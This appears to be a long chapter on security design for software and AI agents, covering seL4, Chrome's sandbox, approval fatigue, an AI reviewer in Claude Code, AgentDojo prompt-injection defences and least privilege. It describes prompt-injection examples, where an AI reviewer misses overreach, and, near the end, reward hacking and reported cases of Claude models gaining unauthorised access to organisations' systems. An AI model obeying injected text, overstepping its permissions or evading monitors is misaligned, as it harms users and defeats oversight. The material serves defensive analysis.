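Several assumptions about the imaginary system favoured the microkernel. The code that passes messages between servers had no flaws of its own, and the designers had succeeded in keeping the servers separate. Biggs and colleagues rated the risk of failing to separate them as low to medium, because commercial systems such as QNX already do it. The application also encrypted its data wherever this would protect it from a hijacked server, which most real applications do not. Other assumptions worked against the microkernel, as Biggs and colleagues assumed that every flaw would have its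 worst possible result and required a trustworthy display, which many programs do not need.

The ratings are hard to check. The paper explains why one file-system flaw would only let an attacker interrupt a service, but the full list of results rates the same flaw as a threat to secrecy and integrity too. When a reader of Heiser's blog asked why two flaws in USB drivers had received different ratings, more than five years had passed and Heiser could not reconstruct the reason. The paper does not report how often the first two raters disagreed.

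Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, which is roughly right for 112 independent flaws. But 74 of the 115 flaws have reference numbers from 2016 or 2017. Twelve of these have nearly consecutive numbers and identical ratings, so they may come from a few related drivers. This means the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Heiser had worked on microkernels for about 25 years by then, so he had a stake in the result. His two co-authors were undergraduates, and he apparently settled the disputed ratings himself. Even with considerable bias, the main finding could still hold. If a third of the 45 flaws that the study counted as eliminated were wrongly rated, the share eliminated would still be 27%. The paper lists its rating for every flaw, so an independent group could repeat the work.

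### What the proof of seL4 covers

Because seL4 is so small, its developers could *verify* it, which means proving mathematically that the code does what a written specification describes. The argument has three parts:

1. The kernel's source code, written in the language C, behaves exactly as the specification describes.
2. The specification enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability between programs.
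3. The machine code that the compiler produces from the C code behaves as the first proof assumes.

The third part removes the need to trust the compiler, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long. Together, the proofs rule out whole classes of error in the kernel, such as crashes and reads beyond the end of a list, so the assurance they provide for this part of the system does not depend on the scenario.

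The first part of seL4's proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If Linux's specification were larger than seL4's in the same proportion as its code, about 3,000 times, the proof would take roughly 9 million times as much work, or 100 million person-years. Proving a specification of size n takes effort proportional to n², but dividing the system into k equal parts and proving each separately reduces this to k(n/k)² = n²/k. That reduction is the best case, because real parts also need specifications of how they interact, and seL4's own functions depend on each other too much to separate.

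seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what can still go wrong. The proofs do not cover about 340 lines of assembly code in the version for Arm processors, or about 1,200 lines that start the system. They assume that the hardware works correctly. They also assume that no device overwrites the kernel, although disks and network cards can often write directly to memory. Such a device needs a verified driver or additional hardware that restricts where it can write. The confidentiality proof excludes timing, so it would not rule out an attack like Spectre. As of March 2026, the proofs also applied only to a single processor core.

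In *BP*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) compared such assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. They found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 along with terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's website explains that its proofs don't guarantee this. Even specialists need time to understand what the proofs establish. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, spent about a week on the main theorem to prepare two lectures about it.

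Murray and van Oorschot's example of a broken assumption is *Rowhammer*, an attack in which a program accesses one part of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring parts. The theorem still holds for its model, in which memory changes only when a program writes to it, but the attack can compromise the real machine. Because of the proof, reviewers don't have to worry about thousands of lines of code and can concentrate on the assumptions.

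### Live attacks on aircraft

The US defence research agency DARPA tested this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. At the start of the programme, attackers took over a small quadcopter. Engineers then rebuilt its software and that of Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. On one of the helicopter's computers, seL4 separated a Linux system that handled the camera from more critical software. Professional attackers started with full control of the Linux system but could not break out of it or disrupt the flight.

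This live attack is better evidence than the Biggs study because it tested a real system. But the engineers changed much more than the kernel, so the trials do not show how much seL4 contributed, and the attackers had limited time. Heiser also reports that DARPA challenged visitors to the 2021 DEF CON hacker conference to steal a drone, and nobody compromised the system based on seL4. That result rules out easy escapes but is weak evidence about what a government could do in a year.

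### Chrome's browser kernel and renderer

A browser has to interpret untrusted web pages, and in older browsers all the code that did so ran with the user's full privileges. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, describes how Google divided the work in Chromium, the open-source browser from which it builds Chrome. The *renderer* interprets pages, runs their scripts and decodes images inside a sandbox. The *browser kernel* keeps passwords and browsing history, contacts the network, and reads and writes files.

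The renderer receives the text of a page and returns a picture of it. After downloading a website's icon, the browser kernel sends even that small image to a renderer for decoding, because image decoders have often had flaws. When a user uploads a photograph, the browser kernel displays the list of files and treats the user's choice as permission for the renderer to access that file but not the rest of the disk.

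Barth and colleagues tested Chromium's division into a renderer and a browser kernel on 129 flaws fixed in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari between July 2007 and July 2008. The 54 most serious flaws let an attacker run arbitrary code. Of these, 38 (70%) would have been in the renderer, where the sandbox would have limited the damage. Another 11 would have been in the browser kernel, and 5 didn't fit either part.

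The renderer had 59% of the code (about 1,000,000 lines, against 700,000 in the browser kernel) but 78% of the serious flaws that fitted one of the two parts. The comparison is rough because the flaws came from different browsers, but it supports the suspicion, raised about OpenSSH, that code exposed to strangers has more than its share of dangerous flaws. Moving more code into the sandbox would have helped little, because in 8 of the 11 browser kernel flaws the kernel passed requests to the operating system without checking them properly, and some part of the browser has to make those requests.

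Like the Biggs study, this was a thought experiment by people who had helped build the system. Barth and colleagues also described a flaw they discovered only after building the sandbox. A malicious page could make the renderer request files from the user's disk or pages from other websites. The browser kernel blocked the file requests, although nobody had designed it with this flaw in mind. It allowed the requests to other websites because ordinary pages need images and scripts from elsewhere.

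### Separating websites from one another

The original design therefore protected the user's files but not the user's accounts. An attacker who took over a renderer could act on behalf of any website and read every password stored in the browser. In the terms used earlier, v was large even when the boundary held. *Browser Security* (Reis, Barth and Pizano) explained that Chrome sometimes put pages from different sites in the same process, because pages embed each other and their scripts interact. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox because they were designed to have direct access to the operating system.

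In 2018 Google turned on *site isolation* for almost all desktop Chrome users. Each renderer process handled pages from only one site, and a page embedded from another site got its own process. The browser kernel could then block a renderer from getting another site's cookies, which keep users logged in. This applied the principle of least common mechanism, since many sites had previously shared a renderer. Google had worked on the change for years, but Spectre made it more urgent because it let attackers read other data in the same process. The extra processes increased Chrome's memory use by roughly a tenth.

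### Where sandboxing reached its limits

Google later concluded that it could not go much further by adding sandboxes to Chrome. The existing ones had kept the browser only just ahead of attackers, and each new sandbox needs another process. Processes use memory, and on Android phones, running more of them makes the system close other apps and tabs more often. According to Chromium's *Memory safety*, about 70% of 912 serious security bugs since 2015 were *memory errors*, in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of its memory. Languages such as C++ allow these errors, while safer languages such as Rust prevent most of them.

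Some components still served every site at once. The largest was the network service, a C++ program that interprets complicated data from anyone on the internet. For years this code ran in the browser kernel's process, and Chrome for Developers' *The Chromium Chronicle #5* says this led to some critical flaws. Google then moved it into a separate process on some platforms. Giving each site its own network service would reduce the damage from a takeover much further, but would also multiply the number of processes.

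Chrome's developers follow a "Rule of Two", under which code may have at most two of three dangerous properties: untrusted input, an unsafe language and high privileges. C++ code that reads web pages must therefore run in a sandbox. Sometimes the sandbox's extra process used too many resources, and developers could not release a feature. Google decided that preventing memory errors now took fewer resources than containing them, which is close to Bernstein's position, but it reached this point only after using sandboxes extensively. Palmer (2021), in *The Limits Of Sandboxing And Next Steps*, called good sandboxing "extremely necessary" and suggested that other applications might be able to use much more of it.

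Some boundaries would still be needed even if programs were written in safer languages. Gaynor's *The impact of memory safety on sandboxing* distinguishes two reasons for taking a function away from a program: the program should not have that power, such as reading the user's files, or the function itself may contain a flaw. For the second reason, a browser might stop renderers from playing sound directly, since a malicious sound file could exploit the audio software. If developers became very confident in the audio software, they could drop that restriction, but they would still need restrictions of the first kind.

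### AI and the search for escapes

Counting known escapes does not give a value for q, because nobody knows how many attackers took over a renderer and then failed to get out. Recent evidence does show that escapes from Chrome's sandbox exist and that AI makes them easier to find. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a system that used Gemini to search Chrome's code early that year. The system found a flaw that let a hijacked renderer trick the browser into reading files on the user's disk. For the more than 13 years that the flaw had been in the code, anyone who knew about it and could take over a renderer could steal files, one of the three main dangers that the original design was meant to prevent.

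Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026) reports that the two versions of Chrome released in June 2026 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the 1,036 fixed in the previous 23 versions combined. The average rose from 45 per version to 536. The October version fixed another 353, most of them memory errors, according to *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes* (Arghire, 2026). Most of these fixes probably did not concern sandbox escapes, and the higher count reflects better searching rather than worse code.

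People outside Google can also look for flaws, especially since Chromium's code is public. *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company XBOW used an OpenAI model to build a "full-chain" attack on Chrome in six days. This kind of attack combines several flaws to get from a malicious web page to control of the machine. XBOW reported its work to Google, which paid XBOW the largest bounty Google had given so far, but a criminal group with a similar model would have no reason to report what it found.

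A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose a boundary has n undiscovered flaws, and an attacker has a chance f of finding each one before the developers fix it. If the discoveries are independent, then

q = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Situation | Flaws (n) | Chance of finding each (f) | Chance of an escape (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| Only attackers use AI | 10 | 10% | 65% |
| Developers first remove nine of the flaws | 1 | 10% | 10% |
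| Developers remove all the flaws | 0 | 10% | 0% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that developers must remove flaws about as fast as attackers get better at finding them to keep q constant. A small core has an advantage because a thorough search might find all the bugs in a kernel with five, while a kernel with 13,000 will probably still have some after years of searching. The model also leaves out the new flaws that developers add with every feature.

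A fix protects only people who have installed it, and attackers can study the fix to learn about the flaw. Google therefore wants to shorten every step from finding a bug in Chrome to restarting the browser. TechSpot's *AI is finding so many Chrome security flaws* reports that the company may start updating Chrome twice a week. AI also helps attackers find flaws in software that nobody updates, such as the program in an old router, but that software doesn't get the fixes. AI has probably weakened the software's boundaries, even though its code hasn't changed.

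### Cheaper proofs

AI may help defenders more by writing proofs, because a proof can show that no flaws of a certain kind remain. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models suit this work well because a *proof checker*, a small program that tests each step, will reject any invalid proof they write. This is another example of economy of mechanism, since only the checker needs to be trustworthy, even if the model is huge and unreliable.

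Less than a year later, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied the idea to 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the libraries' compiled code and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, about 900 times as long as the first seL4 proof, according to Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

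The guarantees are much narrower than seL4's. They cover 239 test programs that feed data to the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For any input under 64 megabytes, each program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs do not show that the programs' output is correct, and they do not cover uses of a library that the test programs leave out. They also assume a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, while most desktop computers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reports a later proof by another team that covers everything one complete Linux program does on an x86 chip.

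Proofs of this kind suit image decoders and similar code, where memory errors are the main danger. They would help less with the code that enforces a boundary. The 13-year-old flaw in Chrome let a renderer make the browser read the wrong file, which can happen without a crash or memory error. Of the 11 serious flaws that Barth and colleagues assigned to the browser kernel, 8 arose because it failed to check requests properly, and many such requests can also be carried out without a crash or memory error. To rule out these mistakes, someone has to specify which files the browser may read for which page, and then prove that the code meets that specification.

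In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that writing specifications and choosing assumptions have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easier to produce. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about verification but points out that verified systems can still have bugs.

Methods for finding flaws are currently more advanced than methods for proving their absence. AI has already searched a browser with millions of lines of code, while the new proofs cover certain uses of libraries and a single x86 program. Large monolithic kernels and browsers will therefore need rapid fixes for years. Designs that already have a small core with a short specification are most likely to gain from AI, because both the search for flaws and the proof can be complete there. Specialists who knew exactly what a kernel should do wrote the specification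 for seL4, but few organisations could specify as precisely what each of their programs should be allowed to do.

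## Human approval and usable security

When nobody can specify in advance which actions are acceptable, designers often let a person decide case by case. When the email assistant's owner confirms each payment on her phone, her approval is the second of the two keys that separation of privilege requires. Her approval protects the account only if she notices the wrong payments. That depends on psychological acceptability, the principle that people must be able to use a protection correctly without much effort.

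### What a second key adds

Saltzer and Schroeder credited R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the two-key idea applies to computers. One of their examples was a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

For two reviewers, A and B, the chance that a bad request gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose two reviewers, A and B, each miss 10% of fraudulent payments. If their mistakes are independent, B misses 10% of the fraudulent payments that A missed, so together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they miss exactly the same payments, together they still miss 10%, and B's review adds delay without catching any more fraud.

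| Share of A's misses that B also misses | Frauds that pass both | Improvement over one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent mistakes) | 1% | tenfold |
| 30% | 3% | about threefold |
| 50% | 5% | twofold |
| 100% (identical mistakes) | 10% | none |

Reviewer B's value therefore depends on how well B does on the cases that reviewer A gets wrong, and B may do much worse on those than on average. A skilful forgery can fool both reviewers, and each may check less carefully because the other is also checking. Attackers make this worse by looking for requests that both will approve.

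Requiring a second approval also blocks more legitimate work. If two reviewers each wrongly refuse 5% of genuine payments, and their errors are independent, requiring both to approve blocks 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of genuine payments.

Two keys can also depend on the same information. If the owner's phone shows only the assistant's description of a payment, a misled assistant may describe a transfer to a stranger as the electricity bill, and she will approve it. The phone should instead show the payee and amount from the payment request the bank received.

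### Why people defeat protection they cannot use

Even experts work around security that gets in their way. *When security gets in the way* describes a meeting attended by specialists in usability, security and privacy. The auditorium was open to the public, but the toilets were in a secure part of the building, so a brick held the connecting door open.

The computer scientist Butler Lampson argued in 2009 that economics mostly explains such behaviour. People want to get their work done, and security takes time from it. If a protection is hard to use or understand, they ignore it or work around it, and Lampson thought they were probably right to, given how unusable most protections were. Organisations don't measure the time their staff lose to security, so they don't demand better products, and vendors have little reason to supply them. Very strict security first stops work and then becomes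 weak, much as a strict default weakens when exceptions accumulate.

Lampson also thought that users lacked a simple and accurate idea of what security does. Without one, they learn only which buttons make a dialog box go away, and most end up approving every request.

Lampson proposed asking people to make fewer decisions. They would keep important data on one machine that accepts software and messages only from accountable sources, and do everything else on another machine that they can reset if something goes wrong. The two could be virtual machines on the same computer. He admitted that nobody knew how to let people move information between them without losing too much security.

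### What Android users noticed

Lampson gave no measurements, but a 2012 study by Felt, Ha and colleagues, *Android Permissions*, tested part of his argument. At the time, Android phones listed an app's permissions once, just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. The study examined whether people noticed and understood these lists. The researchers surveyed 308 people who had responded to advertisements inside Android apps, then watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. They did not reveal their interest in security to the second group until the end, to avoid putting participants on guard.

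In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The observed group was similar: of the 24 participants who had previously installed apps without help, 4 looked at the permissions, 10 knew about the list but didn't look, and 10 were unaware of it. With so few people, the true share could be from 5% to 37%, but the survey makes a figure near 17% more believable.

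Survey respondents also understood permissions poorly. Each answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow, and only 8 of 302 got all three right, though a correct answer had to include every right option and no wrong one. About half of all answers contained at least one right option.

Three of the ten people who knew about the permissions list but ignored it said they used to read it. About 90% of apps showed a permission warning, so users could learn little from it about which apps were dangerous. Still, a fifth of the observed group could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that these people could warn others through app reviews.

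*Habituation* is the gradual loss of attention to a repeated signal. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured it in a three-week experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their own devices. Participants heeded the warnings much less as the weeks passed, but the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing. According to Temple University's *Tuning out security warnings*, nearly 80% of people who saw changing warnings were still behaving safely at the end, compared with 55% of those who saw the same design each time. Varying the design may hold people's attention, but it doesn't help them understand what they are approving.

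### Approval fatigue with coding agents

Coding agents ask for permission far more often than phones do. They write software by editing files and running commands, and a developer may face dozens or hundreds of requests in a day. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

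A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. If 97% of requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they read some of what it shows them. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate is weak evidence that they notice dangerous requests.

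The same article reports a more direct test, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session, but about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers were not risking their own work, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also using the results to justify replacing manual approval with its own product.

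Independent surveys also find that many developers approve requests without much thought. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote. Checking the code can miss the harm, because a command that deletes data or reveals a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

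Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for some type of action, against 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it does not seem to be explained by heavy users both hearing of more incidents and approving more requests. Developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review.

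*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One developer complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Still, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which are riskier. The survey did not use a random sample, and people probably overstate their diligence.

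### A second model as the reviewer

In August 2026 Anthropic began making *auto mode* the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a second model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how much the two kinds of reviewer overlapped, so readers can calculate what each would add to the other.

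| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and the model would still have let through 110 commands (10.4%), compared with 116 (11.0%) for the model alone, so adding a person would hardly have helped. If the testers' and the model's mistakes had been independent, 9.5% (0.864 × 0.110) would have got through. The testers rejected 13.6% of all the commands but only 5% of those the model allowed, probably because some commands looked harmless to both.

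The same calculation applies when one model reviews another, but their mistakes may overlap more. Models trained on similar text may misjudge the same situations, and a prompt injection that fools the agent may also fool a reviewer that reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company tries to keep the reviewer's judgment independent of the agent's. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that the tools return. The agent therefore cannot argue for its action, and instructions on a hostile web page cannot reach the reviewer directly.

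Despite this separation, the agent and the reviewer may both interpret a vague request too broadly. Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than its user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history.

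The reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter checks every action, and a slower check re-examines those the filter flags. The reviewer blocks an action only if both stages flag it. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Requiring both stages to approve an action before it proceeds would have the opposite effect, with fewer misses and more false alarms.

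The reviewer was also tested on artificial attacks that the safety company Apollo Research inserted into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the reviewer, whose miss rate on the full set fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some of the attacks hidden from Anthropic, so the improvement did not come only from learning the examples. But attackers who study the improved reviewer may find other attacks that it misses. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

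### Approving each action or approving a boundary

A user can also approve a boundary once and let the agent work freely inside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox of this kind for the commands that Claude Code runs. These commands can change files only in the current project and connect only to approved servers, and the user receives a request if the agent tries to go further. Both limits are necessary, because a hijacked agent could use open network access to send out the user's secret keys, or open file access to change the files that keep it inside the sandbox.

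Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. Fewer requests should help people stay alert, but even early in a session the testers caught only about one dangerous command in six. The sandbox probably helps more by blocking actions whether or not anyone is paying attention.

The main argument for a boundary is that it limits even actions nobody foresaw, so it can support scenario-independent assurance. Approving each action works only if the person recognises each danger. Someone with the right expertise can also set the boundary. Anthropic concluded that office workers using its Cowork product should not have to judge shell commands, which are typed instructions for controlling a computer, and gave them a fixed boundary instead. Practitioners also seem to like limits, as 82% of those surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were more willing to grant permission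 in an isolated environment.

An agent inside a boundary can still leak data it is allowed to read or damage a project it is allowed to change, according to Anthropic's documentation. Approving actions individually gives the person who set the task a chance to notice that a permitted action makes no sense. Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. Interrupting helps only if they notice the problem before the agent does something irreversible.

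People may also set boundaries badly. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, which in practice allows almost any command. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes software that writes and adjusts the rules automatically, because people tend to disable protections they find inconvenient. This saves users work, but their protection depends on how well the software sets the rules.

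Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways for people to control an AI agent's actions, in an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to decide whether to approve each action. In the second group, a model handled the routine actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money.

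| Arrangement | Overreaching actions blocked | Requests per person |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Model passes on doubtful actions | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Set rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The people who set rules did worst, mainly because most of their rules deferred the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead one by one. The model had referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants in its group, so they were responsible for the misses there too.

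The experiment suggests that having ordinary users write their own rules may bring back most of the decisions the rules were meant to remove. It does not show that firm boundaries fail, since most participants never set one. Yan also added people to the rule-setting group after the initial random assignment, and some of the overreach was mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

A designer could let the email assistant make small payments to known suppliers up to a daily limit, block it from changing the bank's security settings, and have it ask the owner only about new payees. She might then see one request a week instead of fifty a day, and could check it against the invoice. Even if she approved every request without reading it, the assistant could not change the security settings, and a separate cap on payments to new payees would limit her losses.

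## What changes when the component is a language model

The caps on the email assistant's payments would work the same way for an ordinary program. Zhang and colleagues argued in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (May 2025) that developers should deliberately apply the classic principles to agents. These principles have guided designers of secure systems for five decades. Ordinary computers keep instructions and data in the same memory, and websites have often confused the two. Both have led to many attacks. An agent mixes the two even more thoroughly, because any text it reads can change its plan.

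Zhang and colleagues' design, AgentSandbox, divides an assistant much as OpenSSH divides its server. A permanent agent keeps the owner's profile and never communicates with outsiders. For each task, the system starts a temporary agent, gives it only the personal details the task requires, checks its messages to outside services, and deletes it afterwards. If a flight-search tool returns text containing an instruction to reveal the owner's social security number, the temporary agent cannot comply, because it never received the number.

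They tested the design on AgentDojo, which measures resistance to prompt injection using 97 tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel and office work. The table shows averages over the four areas.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 84% | 59% |
| A detector stops the agent if it suspects an injection | 7% | 37% | 19% |
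| A model chooses the tools for each task in advance | 9% | 71% | 60% |
| AgentSandbox | 4% | 82% | 65% |

AgentSandbox stopped most attacks with little loss of usefulness, while the detector made the agent nearly useless. But the test used only one type of attack, which did not adapt to the defence. Some of AgentSandbox's checks also rely on prompted language models, which an attacker might be able to mislead.

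### Why the cure for SQL injection does not transfer

Prompt injection looks like SQL injection, an attack on databases through web forms. A shop's website might take the name a visitor types and insert it into a database command that finds that customer's orders. The database language, SQL, uses quotation marks to show where a name ends, so a visitor can type a name, a closing quotation mark and a second command that deletes the orders. The database receives all this as one piece of text and may carry out both commands.

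Programmers stopped this with *parameterised queries*. The website first sends the command with a gap where the name belongs, and the database works out the command's structure before the website supplies the name. Nothing the visitor types can change that structure, so the database searches for the typed text as a customer's name, even if the text contains a command.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes other attacks with the same cause. In a buffer overflow, input spills past its area of memory and overwrites data that controls the program. Engineers responded partly by making memory either writable or executable, but not both. In cross-site scripting, an attacker posts text that other people's browsers run as a script, so websites now encode such text to make browsers display it instead. In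 all these cases, separating instructions from data worked better than trying to recognise malicious input.

The separation works because SQL, unlike English, has a grammar that lets the database identify which words are commands. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of words and word fragments, and predicts what comes next. A developer can put markers around the email, but the markers are also text, and only the model's training makes it treat them as boundaries. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements showing that neither prompts nor further training reliably creates a usable separation.

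*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to assess CVs. A candidate can hide a sentence in their CV that tells the model to approve them for interview. The author, David C, suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Capabilities could fix the confusion in Hardy's compiler, but he thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix it in a language model. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. If they cannot accept the remaining risk, they may have to do without a language model.

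He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger was allowed to do. This would stop the attack on the bank account, but it would also stop the assistant from paying a genuine invoice that arrived by email, unless a more trusted part of the system took over.

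David C also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. People first described it in the 1990s, but attacks did not peak until around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves. Defaults improved only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now building language models into most of their software before anyone has an equivalent of the parameterised query.

Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave part of the problem. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that agents have to follow some instructions they find while working, such as the documentation for a new tool. Browsers have a similar problem with scripts from other websites and restrict each script according to where it came from. An agent usually can't do the same because it has no reliable record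 of where an instruction came from.

Data can also mislead an agent without containing any instruction. In one known attack, a tool's description includes examples with harmful settings, and the agent copies them. Similarly, a forged invoice with the wrong account number contains no instructions for the email assistant, but the assistant may still pay it. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that separating instructions from data, if anyone achieves it, would prevent many prompt injections but probably not all.

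### Least privilege without a known task

Least privilege depends on somebody knowing what a program is for. A phone app's developer writes it for a fixed set of tasks and can list the permissions they require, and a reviewer can compare that list with the code. But an agent's task is whatever the user has just typed, and there is no task-specific code to review. Christodorescu and colleagues write that the model "represents all possible programs at once". An assistant that must be ready for any request needs all its owner's privileges, so least privilege no longer restricts it. In practice, agents typically have the same access to all their tools, whatever the task.

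*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) describes this as a trade-off between flexibility and security. Developers program most of ordinary software's steps in advance, while an agent can choose its steps as it works, which gives attackers more ways to redirect it. A developer could fix the email assistant's steps: find the invoices, compare them with a list of suppliers, and pay those that match. Least privilege would then work as it does for an ordinary program, but the assistant couldn't do any other task.

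The alternative is to derive the agent's privileges from each request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent that controls a browser to post a comment saying that the work is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a website for managing software projects. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs no other access to GitLab or to the user's browser session. Software can set these limits fairly safely because, at that point, it has read only the user's request.

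Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. By now the agent's working memory contains text from the web page, which an attacker may have written. If software uses that memory to decide the agent's new privileges, the attacker can influence the decision. Erasing the memory before the decision is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned.

Some requests do not contain enough information to set the limits. When the email assistant's owner asks it to pay the invoices that are due, the payees and amounts appear only in the invoices, which other people wrote. Software that reads only her request can allow or forbid payments, but it cannot determine which payees to allow. It needs another trusted source for that, such as a list of suppliers she has approved.

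AgentDojo tested a simple version of this, in which a model chooses the agent's tools in advance. This reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 44% to 9%, but the agent also completed fewer tasks, probably because it sometimes lacked a tool it needed. Attacks succeeded most often in banking, at 15%. Many banking tasks require making payments, so the agent keeps the tool an attacker would want to misuse.

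Users can also set the limits themselves. OpenAI tells them in its documentation to enable only the connections to outside services needed for the current task. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest a model could ask the user about gaps in a request before setting the policy. Both ideas rely on people making good decisions about permissions, which they often failed to do in Yan's experiment.

Deciding where to put the checks is also harder. An agent that controls a browser acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot distinguish buying a ticket from looking at one. Complete mediation requires a point where the system can determine what an action means, and many agents have no such point.

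### When the component looks for gaps itself

A model whose goals differ from its operator's might try to get around its limits even if no attacker has misled it. Training can produce such goals by accident. In *reward hacking*, a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted, for example by tampering with a test instead of solving the problem. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that this tendency may lead agents to evade a security policy.

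Developers have begun to account for such behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 then rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low" instead of "very low". The company said recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

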